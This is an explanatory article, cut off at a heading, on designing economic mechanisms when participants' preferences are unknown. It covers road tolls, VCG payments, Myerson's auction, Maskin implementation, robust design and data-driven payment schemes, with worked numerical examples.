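# Mechanism design when agents' utilities are unknown: how learning from behaviour differs from analytical design

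## What is the problem, and who knows what?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good outcome together. Its subjects include auctions, road tolls, electricity markets and voting systems. A mechanism designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it, whereas most game theorists take the rules as given and predict what the players will do. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying the foundations of the field.

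The designer is whoever sets the rules, also called a planner, principal or regulator in economics. The participants are called agents. Each agent chooses an action, such as a route or a bid, and in some settings the action is a report of what the agent wants. The mechanism is the rule that turns all these actions into an outcome, including who pays what. A utility function puts a number on how much an agent values each outcome. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026), the agents take a joint action a, a mechanism with an adjustable parameter φ maps it to an outcome o(a; φ), and agent i receives utility fᵢ(o(a; φ)). The designer can influence the agents only by adjusting φ, which could be the level of a toll.

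### Two drivers and two roads

Suppose two drivers each choose between a highway and a back road. The highway is worth €8 to a driver who has it alone and €5 to each if both take it, because they slow each other down. The back road is worth €4 to each driver, however many use it. With no toll, each driver does better on the highway whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets €5. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. It is pure because each driver picks a single action with certainty.

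Social welfare, the sum of the agents' utilities, is €10 here. Moving one driver to the back road would raise it to €12, the highest possible sum, so that outcome is socially optimal. Neither driver will volunteer to move, because using the highway earns a driver €1 more (€5 instead of €4), although it costs the other driver €3 (€5 instead of €8). This €3 loss is an externality, the effect of one agent's action on the utility of others, and the driver who causes it has no reason to count it.

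Pareto optimality is a weaker standard. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change helps one agent without harming another. Of the four ways to assign two drivers to two roads, putting both on the highway is Pareto optimal, because moving either driver to the back road cuts that driver's utility from €5 to €4. Yet the total is €2 below the best possible. The two standards agree once agents can pay each other. If one driver stays on the highway and pays the other €1.50 to take the back road, they end up with €6.50 and €5.50, both more than the €5 each gets when they share the highway. This relies on quasi-linear utility, where an agent's utility is the value of the outcome minus the money paid, so payments move welfare between agents without changing the sum.

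If the designer puts a €2 toll on the highway, a driver alone there nets €6, two drivers net €3 each, and the back road still gives €4. Both drivers taking the highway is no longer an equilibrium, but one driver on each road is. Welfare, including the €2 the road authority collects, is then 6 + 4 + 2 = €12. Any toll between €1 and €4 has the same effect.

There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which agents randomise over their actions. If each driver takes the highway with probability 2/3, the highway nets 8 − 2 − 3 × 2/3 = €4 on average, the same as the back road, so neither driver gains by changing that probability. Welfare then averages only €10.67, because the drivers sometimes choose the same road. The same toll can therefore result in a better or a worse equilibrium. Snow and Krishnamurthy acknowledge this limit: they tune a mechanism for the equilibrium they observe and do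 not try to control the others.

### What classical theory already leaves unknown

Older mechanism design theory also dealt with designers who did not know what everybody wanted, though the phrase "mechanism design with unknown utilities" can suggest otherwise. Roughgarden's *How to Think About Mechanism Design* defines the subject by problems whose data the designer does not know at the outset, with bidders' willingness to pay as the standard case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) also puts private information at the centre, and quotes Paul Samuelson's 1954 worry about paying for public goods: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Snow and Krishnamurthy give the same wrong impression when they write that earlier work covers utility functions that "are known or can be designed", but elsewhere in the same paper they correctly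 describe the best-known classical mechanism as relying on agents' own reports.

The Nobel Prize website's *Popular information* (2007) gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano worth x to her and y to Peter. If they trade at price p, she gains p − x and he gains y − p, so trade creates value whenever y exceeds x. Neither knows the other's valuation. Suppose both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if Peter's is higher. Erika then has a reason to overstate her valuation, and Peter to understate his. If both valuations are drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and each names a price that is a linear function of their valuation, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when y exceeds x by at least 1/4 and miss every deal with a smaller gain.

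Nobody in this example knows the utilities, but the analyst can still compute exactly how much trade the parties lose. To do so, the analyst must know that utility is value minus price, which distribution (the prior) the valuations come from, and that the parties can answer a question about price. Approaches to mechanism design differ in how much of this knowledge they assume.

### Four information regimes

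At one extreme, the designer knows the agents' utilities or acts as if it did. Chile and Peru run their wholesale electricity markets this way. *Economic Inefficiencies of Cost-based Electricity Market Designs* (Munoz, Wogrin and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system operator audits each plant's fuel costs and technical limits, estimates the cost of an extra unit of output, and schedules the plants to meet demand at the lowest total cost. Generators submit no bids. A generating firm's utility is its profit, so an operator who knew all its costs would in effect know its utility function.

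The audits fall short of that because they cover direct spending but leave out opportunity costs, such as what a plant gives up by running now when it is allowed only a limited number of starts. Utilities treated as "known" are often someone's estimates. *Price Distortions in Korea's Electricity Market* (2026) reports similar omissions in Korea, where the operator recognises only the cost of a hot start and excludes variable operation and maintenance costs.

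In most wholesale electricity markets, the operator asks the generators instead. In New England and New York, according to *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (2025), each bid in the real-time auction gives a generating unit's maximum quantity and its start-up, incremental and operating costs. Utilities here are private, but agents can report them in a known form, because the operator knows which kinds of cost affect a generator's profit and needs only the numbers, which may be false. Munoz and colleagues explain that bidding true costs is best for a firm too small to move the price, while a large firm can gain by overbidding or holding back capacity. They cite an estimate that non-competitive behaviour by generators caused nearly 60% of the $6.94 billion rise in California's electricity spending between the summers of 1999 and 2000. The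 classical mechanism that relies on reports, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG), sets payments so that each agent does best by reporting truthfully. A designer who can ask agents for their utilities may also hold a prior, as in the piano example.

A third possibility is that the designer has data on what outcomes have been worth, either a sample of valuations or the measured payoffs from each rule the designer tries. Such data exist in sponsored search, the sale of advertising places beside search results. Snow and Krishnamurthy cite work in which the designer learns prices in this market from the realised reward of each allocation. Samples can replace an assumed prior, though agents may still submit bids when the finished auction runs.

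Finally, the designer may see only what agents do. Singapore's Electronic Road Pricing (ERP) comes close to this, since drivers do not report what their trips are worth. The Ministry of Transport's *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates* (2026) says that the charges are meant to manage congestion and are reviewed every quarter based on traffic conditions. The Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* (2026) sets target speeds of 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h on arterial roads. Speeds around Orchard Road had been below the target since October 2025, so the authority raised the charge there from zero to one Singapore dollar on weekdays between 11:00 and 19:00, according to its *Revised ERP Rates from 7 September 2026* (2026). In the next review, it announced one-dollar increases on two expressways and temporary cuts at 12 locations for the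 school holidays, when it expects less traffic, according to AsiaOne's *ERP rates to go up at 2 expressways from Jan 4* (2026).

Speeds reveal slightly more than actions alone, since delay is part of what drivers dislike. But they don't show what a trip was worth, or how much a driver lost by staying at home because of the charge. Snow and Krishnamurthy study the strict version, in which the designer observes only actions and has no reports, measured payoffs or prior. They still assume that utilities are concave, increasing and differentiable, and their result is socially optimal equilibrium play only if the agents are playing Nash equilibria.

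### Analytical and learning-based rules

A mechanism is analytical if the designer derives its rules by proof from stated assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives Myerson's 1981 single-item auction as the most prominent case. If bidders' values are private and independent, with known distributions, a formula yields the auction with the highest expected revenue. A mechanism is learning-based if the designer starts with an adjustable rule and changes it in response to data. According to *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026), Conitzer and Sandholm introduced the idea of having a computer find a mechanism for one specific problem in 2002. In more recent work, a neural network computes the allocation and payments from the bids. The designer trains it on sampled valuations and adds a penalty whenever bidders could gain by misreporting.

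Designers can use either analytical methods or learning, whether they know the agents' utilities or rely on reports. A designer who knows every utility can solve for the best toll, as in the two-road example, or tune it on simulated drivers when the equations are too hard. With reports available, the designer can use VCG, which comes from a proof, or a learning method such as the auction design Snow and Krishnamurthy cite, in which the auctioneer keeps updating a statistical model of the bidders' valuations.

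When samples of agents' valuations are available, researchers increasingly combine learning with analytical design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an auction for several items, learned from randomly drawn valuations, that earned up to 13% more in simulation than selling each item separately by Myerson's formula. The simulation doesn't show how much more a better auction might earn. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) addresses that kind of question by using theory to formulate an upper bound on the revenue of any mechanism, and deep learning to compute the bound where algebra is infeasible.

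A designer who sees only agents' actions usually has too little information to derive a toll in advance, but can still prove results about the search for one. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) studies a designer who knows the road network, the travel demands and a target pattern of traffic, but not how delay on each road depends on the number of cars. The designer posts tolls and watches where the traffic settles. If it misses the target, the observed pattern rules out a region of the remaining combinations of tolls and delay functions, and the designer picks the next tolls from what is left. The paper proves that the number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The designer never learns the delay functions, and could not, because different functions can produce the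 same traffic under every toll. The method combines learning from behaviour with analytical design, using observed traffic to find the tolls and a proof to bound the number of trials.

### Three goals that need different knowledge

That search began from a target somebody had already chosen, such as keeping traffic away from hospitals and schools. Besides steering agents to a chosen action profile, a designer can aim to maximise social welfare or revenue. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats both of these as legitimate goals for the theory.

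A variant of the two-road example, in which the back road congests instead of the highway, shows why the goal matters. The highway is worth €8 to each driver however many use it, and the back road is worth €7 to a driver alone and €4 to each of two. Choosing the highway over the back road still gains a driver €4 if the other driver is on the back road and €1 if the other is on the highway, so the drivers react to every toll exactly as they did in the first version. The table gives the pure equilibria, with toll revenue counted in welfare.

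| Highway toll | What the drivers do | Revenue | Welfare if the highway congests | Welfare if the back road congests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both take the highway | €0 | €10 | €16 |
| €2 | One on each road | €2 | €12 | €15 |
| €3.90 | One on each road | €3.90 | €12 | €15 |
| €5 | Both take the back road | €0 | €8 | €8 |

A designer who wants one car on each road can see whether a toll achieves that. A designer who wants revenue can measure it at each toll, and it peaks just under €4 in both versions. Setting the right price before trying any is harder, because Myerson's formula requires the distribution of valuations. Trying out tolls doesn't help a designer who wants to increase welfare, because a €2 toll raises welfare by €2 in one version and lowers it by €1 in the other, while drivers behave identically in both.

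Barman, Bhaskar and Swamy (2015), in *Computing Optimal Tolls in Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, use the same idea to prove that no procedure that observes traffic alone can find the tolls that minimise total delay. They construct two networks in which traffic responds identically to any tolls but the optimal tolls differ. If the designer also observes total delay, it can find the optimal tolls by using the method of Bhaskar and colleagues to bring about one traffic pattern after another, recording the delay each time, and searching for the minimum. The search succeeds because total delay is a convex function of the traffic, so every local minimum is a global one. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, independently obtained a similar result for an authority that wants to minimise congestion.

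Snow and Krishnamurthy try to maximise social welfare from agents' actions alone. They can do this because they test only whether some utility functions exist under which the observed play would maximise the sum of utilities. These need not be the agents' real utility functions. Singapore's authority avoids the need to know drivers' utilities by targeting a traffic speed. It can check whether cars around Orchard Road move at 20 to 30 km/h, but it cannot learn from the speeds whether the trips that the charge discouraged were worth more than the time it saved.

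## What do analytical mechanisms need to know?

A designer who can ask agents for their valuations has more information than a road authority that sees only traffic speeds, as long as the agents have no reason to lie. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists before 1970 generally believed that people would always have a reason to lie about how much they valued public goods. William Vickrey had published a way to remove that reason in auctions in 1961, but Ausubel and Milgrom recount in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that the profession largely ignored it for a decade. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then found payments that remove the reason to lie for a very wide range of joint decisions, in what is now called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

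### Charging each agent for its effect on the others

Suppose the designer must choose a decision x. Agent i values it at vᵢ(x) and pays pᵢ, so its utility is vᵢ(x) − pᵢ. The designer asks every agent for its valuation of every possible decision and picks x*, the decision with the highest total reported value. In *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, Levin (2009) derives the payments by requiring only that agent i's report not change the total payoff of everyone else, including the designer.

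If agent i reported a value of zero for every decision, the designer would simply do what suits the others best. Call the total they would then get V₋ᵢ. When agent i reports its actual valuations, the others get the sum of vⱼ(x*) over all j ≠ i, and the designer collects pᵢ. Setting the two totals equal gives

pᵢ = V₋ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*)

so each agent pays for the externality it causes. The designer can add an amount hᵢ to the payment without affecting incentives, provided hᵢ depends only on the other agents' reports. With hᵢ = 0, only a pivotal agent pays, meaning one whose report changes the decision.

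To see why the truth is the best report, substitute the payment into agent i's utility:

vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*) − V₋ᵢ

Agent i cannot influence V₋ᵢ, so its report matters only through the choice of x*. It wants x* to maximise the first two terms, which add its own true valuation to the others' reported ones. The designer maximises the sum of all reported valuations, so if agent i reports truthfully, the designer maximises exactly what agent i wants, and no lie can do better. This holds whatever the others report, honest or not, which makes truth-telling a dominant strategy.

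Suppose three agents value a public project at +20, +5 and −15, after subtracting each agent's share of the cost. The total is +10, so the designer builds the project.

| Agent | Net value | Decision without this agent | Others' total without it | Others' total with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | Don't build | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 2 | +5 | Build | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 3 | −15 | Build | +25 | +25 | 0 |

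Only agent 1 is pivotal, and it pays 10. It would pay the same amount if it reported any other value above 10. If it reported less than 10, the project would not go ahead, and agent 1 would lose its net gain of 10. Agent 3 could block the project by reporting −26, but it would then owe 25 to avoid a loss of 15.

The designer now holds a surplus of 10. If it refunds the money equally, each agent receives 3.33, and agent 3 has a reason to lie. By reporting −24 instead of −15, agent 3 leaves the decision unchanged but raises agent 1's payment to 19 and makes agent 2 pivotal with a payment of 4. Agent 3's share of the refund grows to 7.67. Burning the surplus would keep truthful reporting optimal for every agent, but it would waste the money.

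Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that, in general, no choice of hᵢ can return the surplus safely. Levin gives a small example in which one item must go to bidder 1, whose value is 1 or 3, or to bidder 2, whose value is 2 or 4. The higher bidder wins and pays the loser's value, and each bidder i also pays hᵢ, which depends on the other's report. For the payments to cancel out, the two h terms must add up to −1 when the values are (1, 2) and −3 when they are (3, 4), for a total of −4. They must also add up to −1 for (1, 4) and −2 for (3, 2), for a total of −3. Both pairs of cases use the same four h terms, so the totals would have to be equal, and no balanced choice exists. Green and Laffont, and later Bengt Holmström, also showed that where valuations vary continuously, only VCG payments make truth-telling dominant while always selecting the best decision, so the designer cannot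 use another kind of payment instead.

VCG distinguishes the two versions of the two-road example, which tolls could not. Drivers report what each of the four assignments is worth to them, including how much they mind sharing a road. If the highway congests, the designer sends one driver to each road and charges the highway driver €4, because the other driver could otherwise have had an empty highway worth €8 instead of a back road worth €4. If the back road congests, both drivers take the highway and neither pays. The designer learns how one driver's choice of road affects the other from the other driver's report, because the choice itself carries no information about that effect.

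### The revelation principle

The revelation principle shows that a designer loses nothing by asking agents for their valuations outright, even though real institutions use haggling, tolls or several rounds of bids. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a mechanism in which agents report their private information, honesty is an equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same.

In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) proves this by imagining a mediator. Each agent confidentially reports its private information to the mediator, who works out what the agent would have done in the original mechanism, including any lies, and does it on the agent's behalf. An agent who could gain by deceiving the mediator could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original mechanism, but in equilibrium no agent can gain that way.

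The mediator must know the equilibrium strategies, which usually depend on a prior, so the revelation principle is mainly a tool for proofs. It lets a theorist show that no mechanism can achieve a goal by checking only those in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. Myerson applies it to a sale between two people. The seller values an object at $0 or $80 and the buyer values it at $20 or $100, each with probability 1/2, and neither knows the other's value. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller values the object at $80 and the buyer values it at $20.

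Suppose the mediator recommends trade whenever it is worthwhile, at the midpoint of the two reported values. A seller whose value is $0 gets $10 or $50 by reporting honestly, an average of $30. If the seller claims $80 instead, only the $100 buyer trades, but at $90, so the seller averages $45 and does better by lying. Among plans that treat the two sides alike and give neither a reason to lie, the best one makes trade less likely when a side claims to be reluctant. If exactly one side is eager to trade (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), they trade with probability 5/6, at the reluctant side's value of $20 or $80. An eager seller now averages $33.33 whether honest or lying, but the two sides miss a worthwhile trade with probability 1/12.

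Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism realises every worthwhile trade when the two parties' ranges of possible values overlap, participation is voluntary and nobody subsidises the deal. Any rule would therefore miss some worthwhile piano sales in the earlier example. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that when values are also uniformly distributed, the midpoint rule achieves the highest gains from trade of any mechanism.

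Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found payments that balance the budget and still lead to the best decision, by requiring only that honesty is best on average given a known prior. Some agents would then rather stay out, so participation has to be compulsory. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when a project needs everyone's consent, the chance of funding it tends to zero as the group grows, even in a case where everyone knows that all could gain. The Academy links this result to the history of French villages, which required unanimity before enclosing fields or draining marshes and did both much later than English villages, which had no such requirement.

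### Myerson's auction and a wrong prior

A seller who wants revenue rather than welfare has a different problem, which Myerson solved for a single item in 1981. Consider one buyer first. Let F(v) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most v, and f(v) the density of that distribution. A seller who posts a price p earns p(1 − F(p)) on average. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best price is the one at which the following expression, the virtual value, equals zero:

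ψ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

The virtual value is the extra revenue from also selling to buyers with value v. It is lower than v because the seller must cut the price to reach them, and every buyer with a higher value then pays less too.

With several bidders whose values are independent, the seller gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeps it if all are negative. The winner pays the lowest value at which it would still have won. This works as long as ψ increases with v. If all bidders' values come from the same distribution, the result is a second-price auction with a reserve price. The highest bidder wins if its bid is at least the reserve, and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher. For values uniform on [0, 1], ψ(v) = 2v − 1, so the reserve price is 1/2, however many bidders take part.

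An auction designed for revenue treats bidders differently when their values come from different distributions. Suppose A's value is uniform on [0, 1] and B's on [0, 2], so that their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If A's value is 0.7 and B's is 1.1, their virtual values are 0.4 and 0.2, so A wins although B values the item more. Favouring the weaker bidder forces the stronger one to bid higher, but it also means that the item sometimes goes to a bidder who doesn't value it most, just as the reserve price sometimes leaves it unsold.

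Myerson's auction, unlike VCG, requires a prior. Suppose a seller believes a single buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1] and so asks for 1/2, but the value is actually uniform on [0, 2]. The buyer accepts with probability 3/4, so revenue averages 0.375. The best price is 1, which sells half the time and earns 0.5 on average, so the mistake costs the seller a quarter of the possible revenue. The opposite mistake is worse, because a seller who believes the range is [0, 2] and asks for 1 sells nothing when the true range is [0, 1].

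### The other assumptions

The two mechanisms otherwise rest on much the same foundations.

| Assumption | VCG | Myerson's auction |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Valuations of every decision | Valuation of the item |
| Money | Unlimited payments | Unlimited payments |
| Quasi-linear utility | Required | Required, with risk-neutral bidders |
| Form of utility | Each agent knows its own value, and others' information would not change it | The same |
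| Prior | Not required | Required |
| Behaviour | Agents use their dominant strategy | Agents play an equilibrium, which is in dominant strategies in the second-price version |

Analytical mechanisms often rely on payments to give agents a reason to report truthfully. Without payments, designers are constrained by a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. If three or more options can each win and agents may rank them in any order, the only rule under which nobody ever gains by misreporting is a dictatorship, in which one agent's favourite always wins. Under plurality voting, for instance, a supporter of a hopeless candidate can do better by voting for their second choice.

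Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* derives the theorem from Kenneth Arrow's earlier one about combining individual rankings into a collective ranking. A voting rule that nobody can manipulate can be used to compare any two candidates by moving both to the top of every ballot and seeing which one the rule elects. Nisan shows that these comparisons form a collective ranking that satisfies Arrow's conditions, and Arrow had proved that such a ranking always copies one particular voter's. Mechanisms that use money can avoid the theorem because payments measure how much an agent prefers one option to another and let the designer charge for influence. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, since a majority vote between them gives nobody a reason to lie.

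Quasi-linear utility fails when agents run out of cash. Levin describes a bidder who values item A at 200 and item B at 100 but has a budget of 150. If the bidder reports its true values, it may be charged more than it can pay. If it caps its bids at 150 for A, 100 for B and 150 for both, the designer will conclude that B adds nothing once the bidder has A. More generally, if a euro matters more to a poor agent than to a rich one, payments no longer transfer utility between agents one for one, and the sum of money values no longer measures the sum of utilities.

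Reporting utilities can also take agents a lot of work. In an auction of 20 different items, a bidder who cares about combinations has 1,048,575 packages to value. Levin lists this complexity and the amount of information bidders must reveal among the reasons Vickrey auctions are rare, although Facebook has since used VCG to sell advertisements. Where agents only choose roads or quantities, the designer has no reports from which to compute a VCG payment.

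Finally, when honesty is a dominant strategy, no bidder can gain by lying alone, but a group may gain by lying together. In another of Levin's examples, one bidder values items A and B together at 10, and two others want one item each, worth 2 to them. If everyone bids honestly, the package bidder wins both items. If the two small bidders each report 9 instead, they win and pay only 1 apiece, so both gain, while the total value falls from 10 to 4. Revenue can be very low even without collusion. If the small bidders' true values are 9 each, they still pay a total of 2, although the package bidder was willing to pay 10.

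### When the agents know each other's preferences

A mechanism with an honest equilibrium may also have other equilibria. The midpoint rule for selling a piano has infinitely many others, and according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences their welfare ranges from the best achievable down to zero. Eric Maskin asked when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one. In his setting, the agents know each other's preferences but the designer does not. This might be true of a home buyer and a builder who have discussed a house at length, or of a few neighbours, but is unlikely to be true of drivers on an expressway.

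*Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007) gives the example of an energy authority choosing one fuel for Alice and Bob. Both consumers care mostly about the present in state 1 and mostly about the future in state 2.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas | Nuclear | Nuclear | Oil |
| 2 | Oil | Oil | Gas | Gas |
| 3 | Coal | Coal | Coal | Coal |
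| 4 | Nuclear | Gas | Oil | Nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not. If it simply asks them, and flips a coin when they disagree, Alice always answers "state 2" because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob always answers "state 1". The coin then picks the right fuel half the time. Instead, the authority can let Alice choose a row and Bob a column of this table:

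| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: top | Oil | Coal |
| Alice: bottom | Nuclear | Gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers left whichever row Alice picks. Knowing this, Alice picks top, and they get oil. In state 2, Alice prefers bottom whichever column Bob picks, so Bob picks right and they get gas. Each state has a single Nash equilibrium, which produces the outcome the authority wanted.

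Whether such a table exists depends on a condition called Maskin monotonicity. If an outcome is optimal in one state, and in a second state no agent ranks it lower against any alternative than before, then it must be optimal in the second state too. This is because an equilibrium that produces the outcome in the first state is still an equilibrium in the second, since no agent has gained a reason to deviate. Suppose Bob's ranking stays as it is in state 1, and Alice's changes only in that nuclear power overtakes coal. If the authority then wants nuclear power instead of oil, no mechanism can guarantee oil in state 1 and nuclear power after the change.

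Maskin also proved a partial converse, that with at least three agents a designer can implement any monotonic goal that satisfies "no veto power", meaning that an outcome counts as optimal whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first. Having a third agent helps because the designer can identify a lone deviator by comparing it with the others, whereas with two agents the designer may not be able to tell which one deviated.

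The designer in this theory does not know the agents' actual preferences, but it must know every state that could occur, how the agents would rank the outcomes in each state, and which outcome it would want in each. It must also be sure that the agents know which state has occurred.

### Wilson's objection and robust design

In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson objected that game theorists assumed too much to be common knowledge among participants. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Trading rules may well be common knowledge, but one bidder's probability estimate of another's preferences rarely is. Wilson wrote that "only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality." *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) takes this passage as its starting point.

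Some well-known results depend on such assumptions. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 how a seller could take the bidders' entire gain when their values are correlated. Each bidder's value then determines its beliefs about the other bids, so the seller can attach to each report a side bet on those bids that breaks even for an honest bidder and loses heavily for a liar. Zvika Neeman showed that the scheme fails if bidders with the same beliefs can have different values, because the seller can no longer infer a bidder's value from its beliefs. Hanming Fang and Morris studied a milder departure from the standard model, in which each bidder has a noisy signal of its rival's value. First-price and second-price auctions earn the same on average in the standard model, but with these signals they earn different amounts, and either can earn more depending on the case.

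Bergemann and Morris respond by describing each agent in more detail. An agent's type includes its valuation, its beliefs about the others' valuations, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. The designer assumes less common knowledge by placing fewer restrictions on these types, and then looks for outcomes it can achieve whatever the agents believe.

A designer who cannot rely on agents' beliefs can often consider only mechanisms with an ex post equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent regrets its honest report after learning everyone else's information, provided the others were honest too. Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design*, prove that in two broad classes of problem, a designer can reach a goal under every possible set of beliefs exactly when it can reach it ex post. The first class covers goals that specify a single outcome for each combination of preferences,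 and the second covers quasi-linear settings without limits on payments. If each agent's value depends only on its own information, ex post honesty is the same as dominant-strategy honesty, so a welfare-maximising designer who refuses to rely on beliefs ends up with VCG and its unbalanced budget. The equivalence can break down when payments must balance, so the budget problem that Green and Laffont identified still constrains robust design.

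### Asking for demand instead of values

Clock auctions reduce how much agents have to report. The auctioneer announces a price, the bidders state how much they want at that price, and the price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply. With one item, a bidder does best by staying in until the price reaches the bidder's value for the item. The last bidder pays roughly the second-highest value, as in a second-price auction, but never reveals how much more it would have paid. The auctioneer learns only a bound on a bidder's value from each answer. For example, a bidder still in at €50 values the item at €50 or more.

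When several units are for sale, stating demand honestly may no longer be a bidder's best strategy. Suppose there are two identical units. A values the first at 10 and a second at 9, while B wants only one and values it at 8. If both state their true demand, B drops out at 8 and A buys both units for 16, a gain of 3. If A asks for only one unit from the start, demand equals supply at a price of zero, and A gains 10. B then gets the other unit, so the total value is 18 instead of 19.

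Lawrence Ausubel's version of the clock auction restores the incentive to bid honestly by charging a different price for each unit. At a price of zero, B wants only one of the two units, so A is certain of the other and gets it for nothing. A secures the second unit when B drops out at 8. A pays 8 in total, which is the VCG payment because B would have gained 8 if A had not taken part. A now gains 11 by bidding honestly, compared with 10 by asking for only one unit.

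Changing the question still leaves the assumptions that bidders know their values, have enough money and have quasi-linear utility. Ausubel's rule also requires that each additional unit be worth no more to a bidder than the one before. When the items differ, item prices can fail if some items are complements, which are worth more together than apart. Suppose one bidder values A and B together at 10 and has no use for either alone, while another wants only one item and values either at 6. The first bidder should get both. To deter the second, each item must be priced at at least 6, but then the package costs at least 12, which the first bidder will not pay. Since no pair of item prices leads to the best allocation, the auctioneer has to let bidders name prices for packages, which brings back much of the original complexity.

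### When agents know something about a shared state

All these mechanisms become harder to design when one agent's information affects what an outcome is worth to another. An oil company's survey of a drilling site, for example, would change its rivals' bids. Economists have extended VCG to some of these cases, but Chung and Ely show that the extended mechanism generally has no dominant strategies and has many equilibria, a good number of them inefficient.

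Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, prove that reports alone can fail even in a simple setting. Imagine that two agents must agree on the height x of a sea wall. The right height depends on ω, the unknown severity of future floods, and each agent i also has a personal preference θᵢ for a higher or lower wall. Agent i's utility, before payments, is −(x − θᵢ − ω)², and it holds a private signal sᵢ about ω. The best height is the average of the two preferences plus the best estimate of ω from both signals:

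x* = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 + E[ω | s₁, s₂]

Agent 1 can raise the wall by overstating its taste for height or by exaggerating its evidence of floods, and the payments must discourage both. If only preferences were private, agent 1 would have to receive the VCG payment

h₁ − (θ₁ − θ₂)²/4 − Var[ω | s₁, s₂]

where h₁ does not depend on the reported θ₁. If only signals were private, it would have to receive

k₁ − (θ₁ − θ₂) E[ω | s₁, s₂]

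where k₁ does not depend on the reported s₁. A payment rule that works for both must equal both expressions at once. Now compare two different signals for agent 1, holding everything else fixed. k₁ cancels out, and the change in h₁ must include (θ₁ − θ₂) times the change in the estimate of ω. That product varies with θ₁, which h₁ cannot do. No payment based on reports alone therefore achieves the best height with honesty as an ex post equilibrium, unless agent 1's signal adds nothing to the estimate.

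The remedy is to delay the final payments. The designer chooses x from the reports as before, waits for data about ω, and then pays each agent the others' utility calculated from their reported preferences and the observed ω. An agent who exaggerated the flood risk now faces payments that depend on actual floods. In one version of the scheme, agent i's expected payment is

(E[ω | s₁, s₂] − E[ω | sⱼ])² − (θᵢ − θⱼ)²/4

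where j is the other agent. The agent earns money for improving the estimate and pays for pulling the decision towards its own taste. If its signal moves the estimate by 3 and its taste differs from the other's by 2, it can expect to receive 9 − 1 = 8.

The data need not be perfect. In the version published in 2025, Bergemann and colleagues state that honesty remains an exact equilibrium if the estimate of ω is unbiased and utilities are affine in ω (linear plus a constant). For other utilities, agents may gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks to zero as the estimate converges to the truth. Claudio Mezzetti had earlier proposed that agents report their realised payoffs in a second round, which assumes that they can observe those payoffs. Bergemann and colleagues need no second round, but their proof requires that agents know how the estimate arises and that no agent's utility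 depends directly on another's preferences.

Online advertising often uses payments of this kind, charging advertisers per click rather than per display. If every advert in a slot would attract clicks at the same rate, charging the winner the second-highest value per click makes honesty an equilibrium. If click rates differ, an advertiser can gain by exaggerating its own. Suppose advertiser 1 gains €3 per click and expects clicks on 10% of displays, while advertiser 2 gains €2 and expects 20%. The slot should go to advertiser 2, who gains €0.40 per display against €0.30. But advertiser 1 can claim a rate of 100%, win, and pay €2 per click, which leaves it €0.10 per display.

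To charge advertiser 1 correctly, the platform needs to know how many clicks advertiser 2 would have received, but it cannot observe clicks on an advert it did not show. It could estimate this from other auctions, or by occasionally showing the losing advert. If it showed the losing advert in 1% of displays, it would have to charge the winner 100 times the loser's value, or €200 in this example, for each click on that advert. The same approach extends to text that a large language model writes and advertisers pay to influence, with users' later behaviour as the data.

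## What changes when a mechanism is learned from samples of valuations?

A seller who believes the wrong prior can lose much of the possible revenue, but can use past data instead. Yahoo used recent bids to guide the reserve prices in its keyword auctions, as Cole and Roughgarden report in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2015). Such a seller doesn't know the distribution of valuations, but still knows that utility is value minus price, and the bidders still report their values.

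### Pricing from one sample

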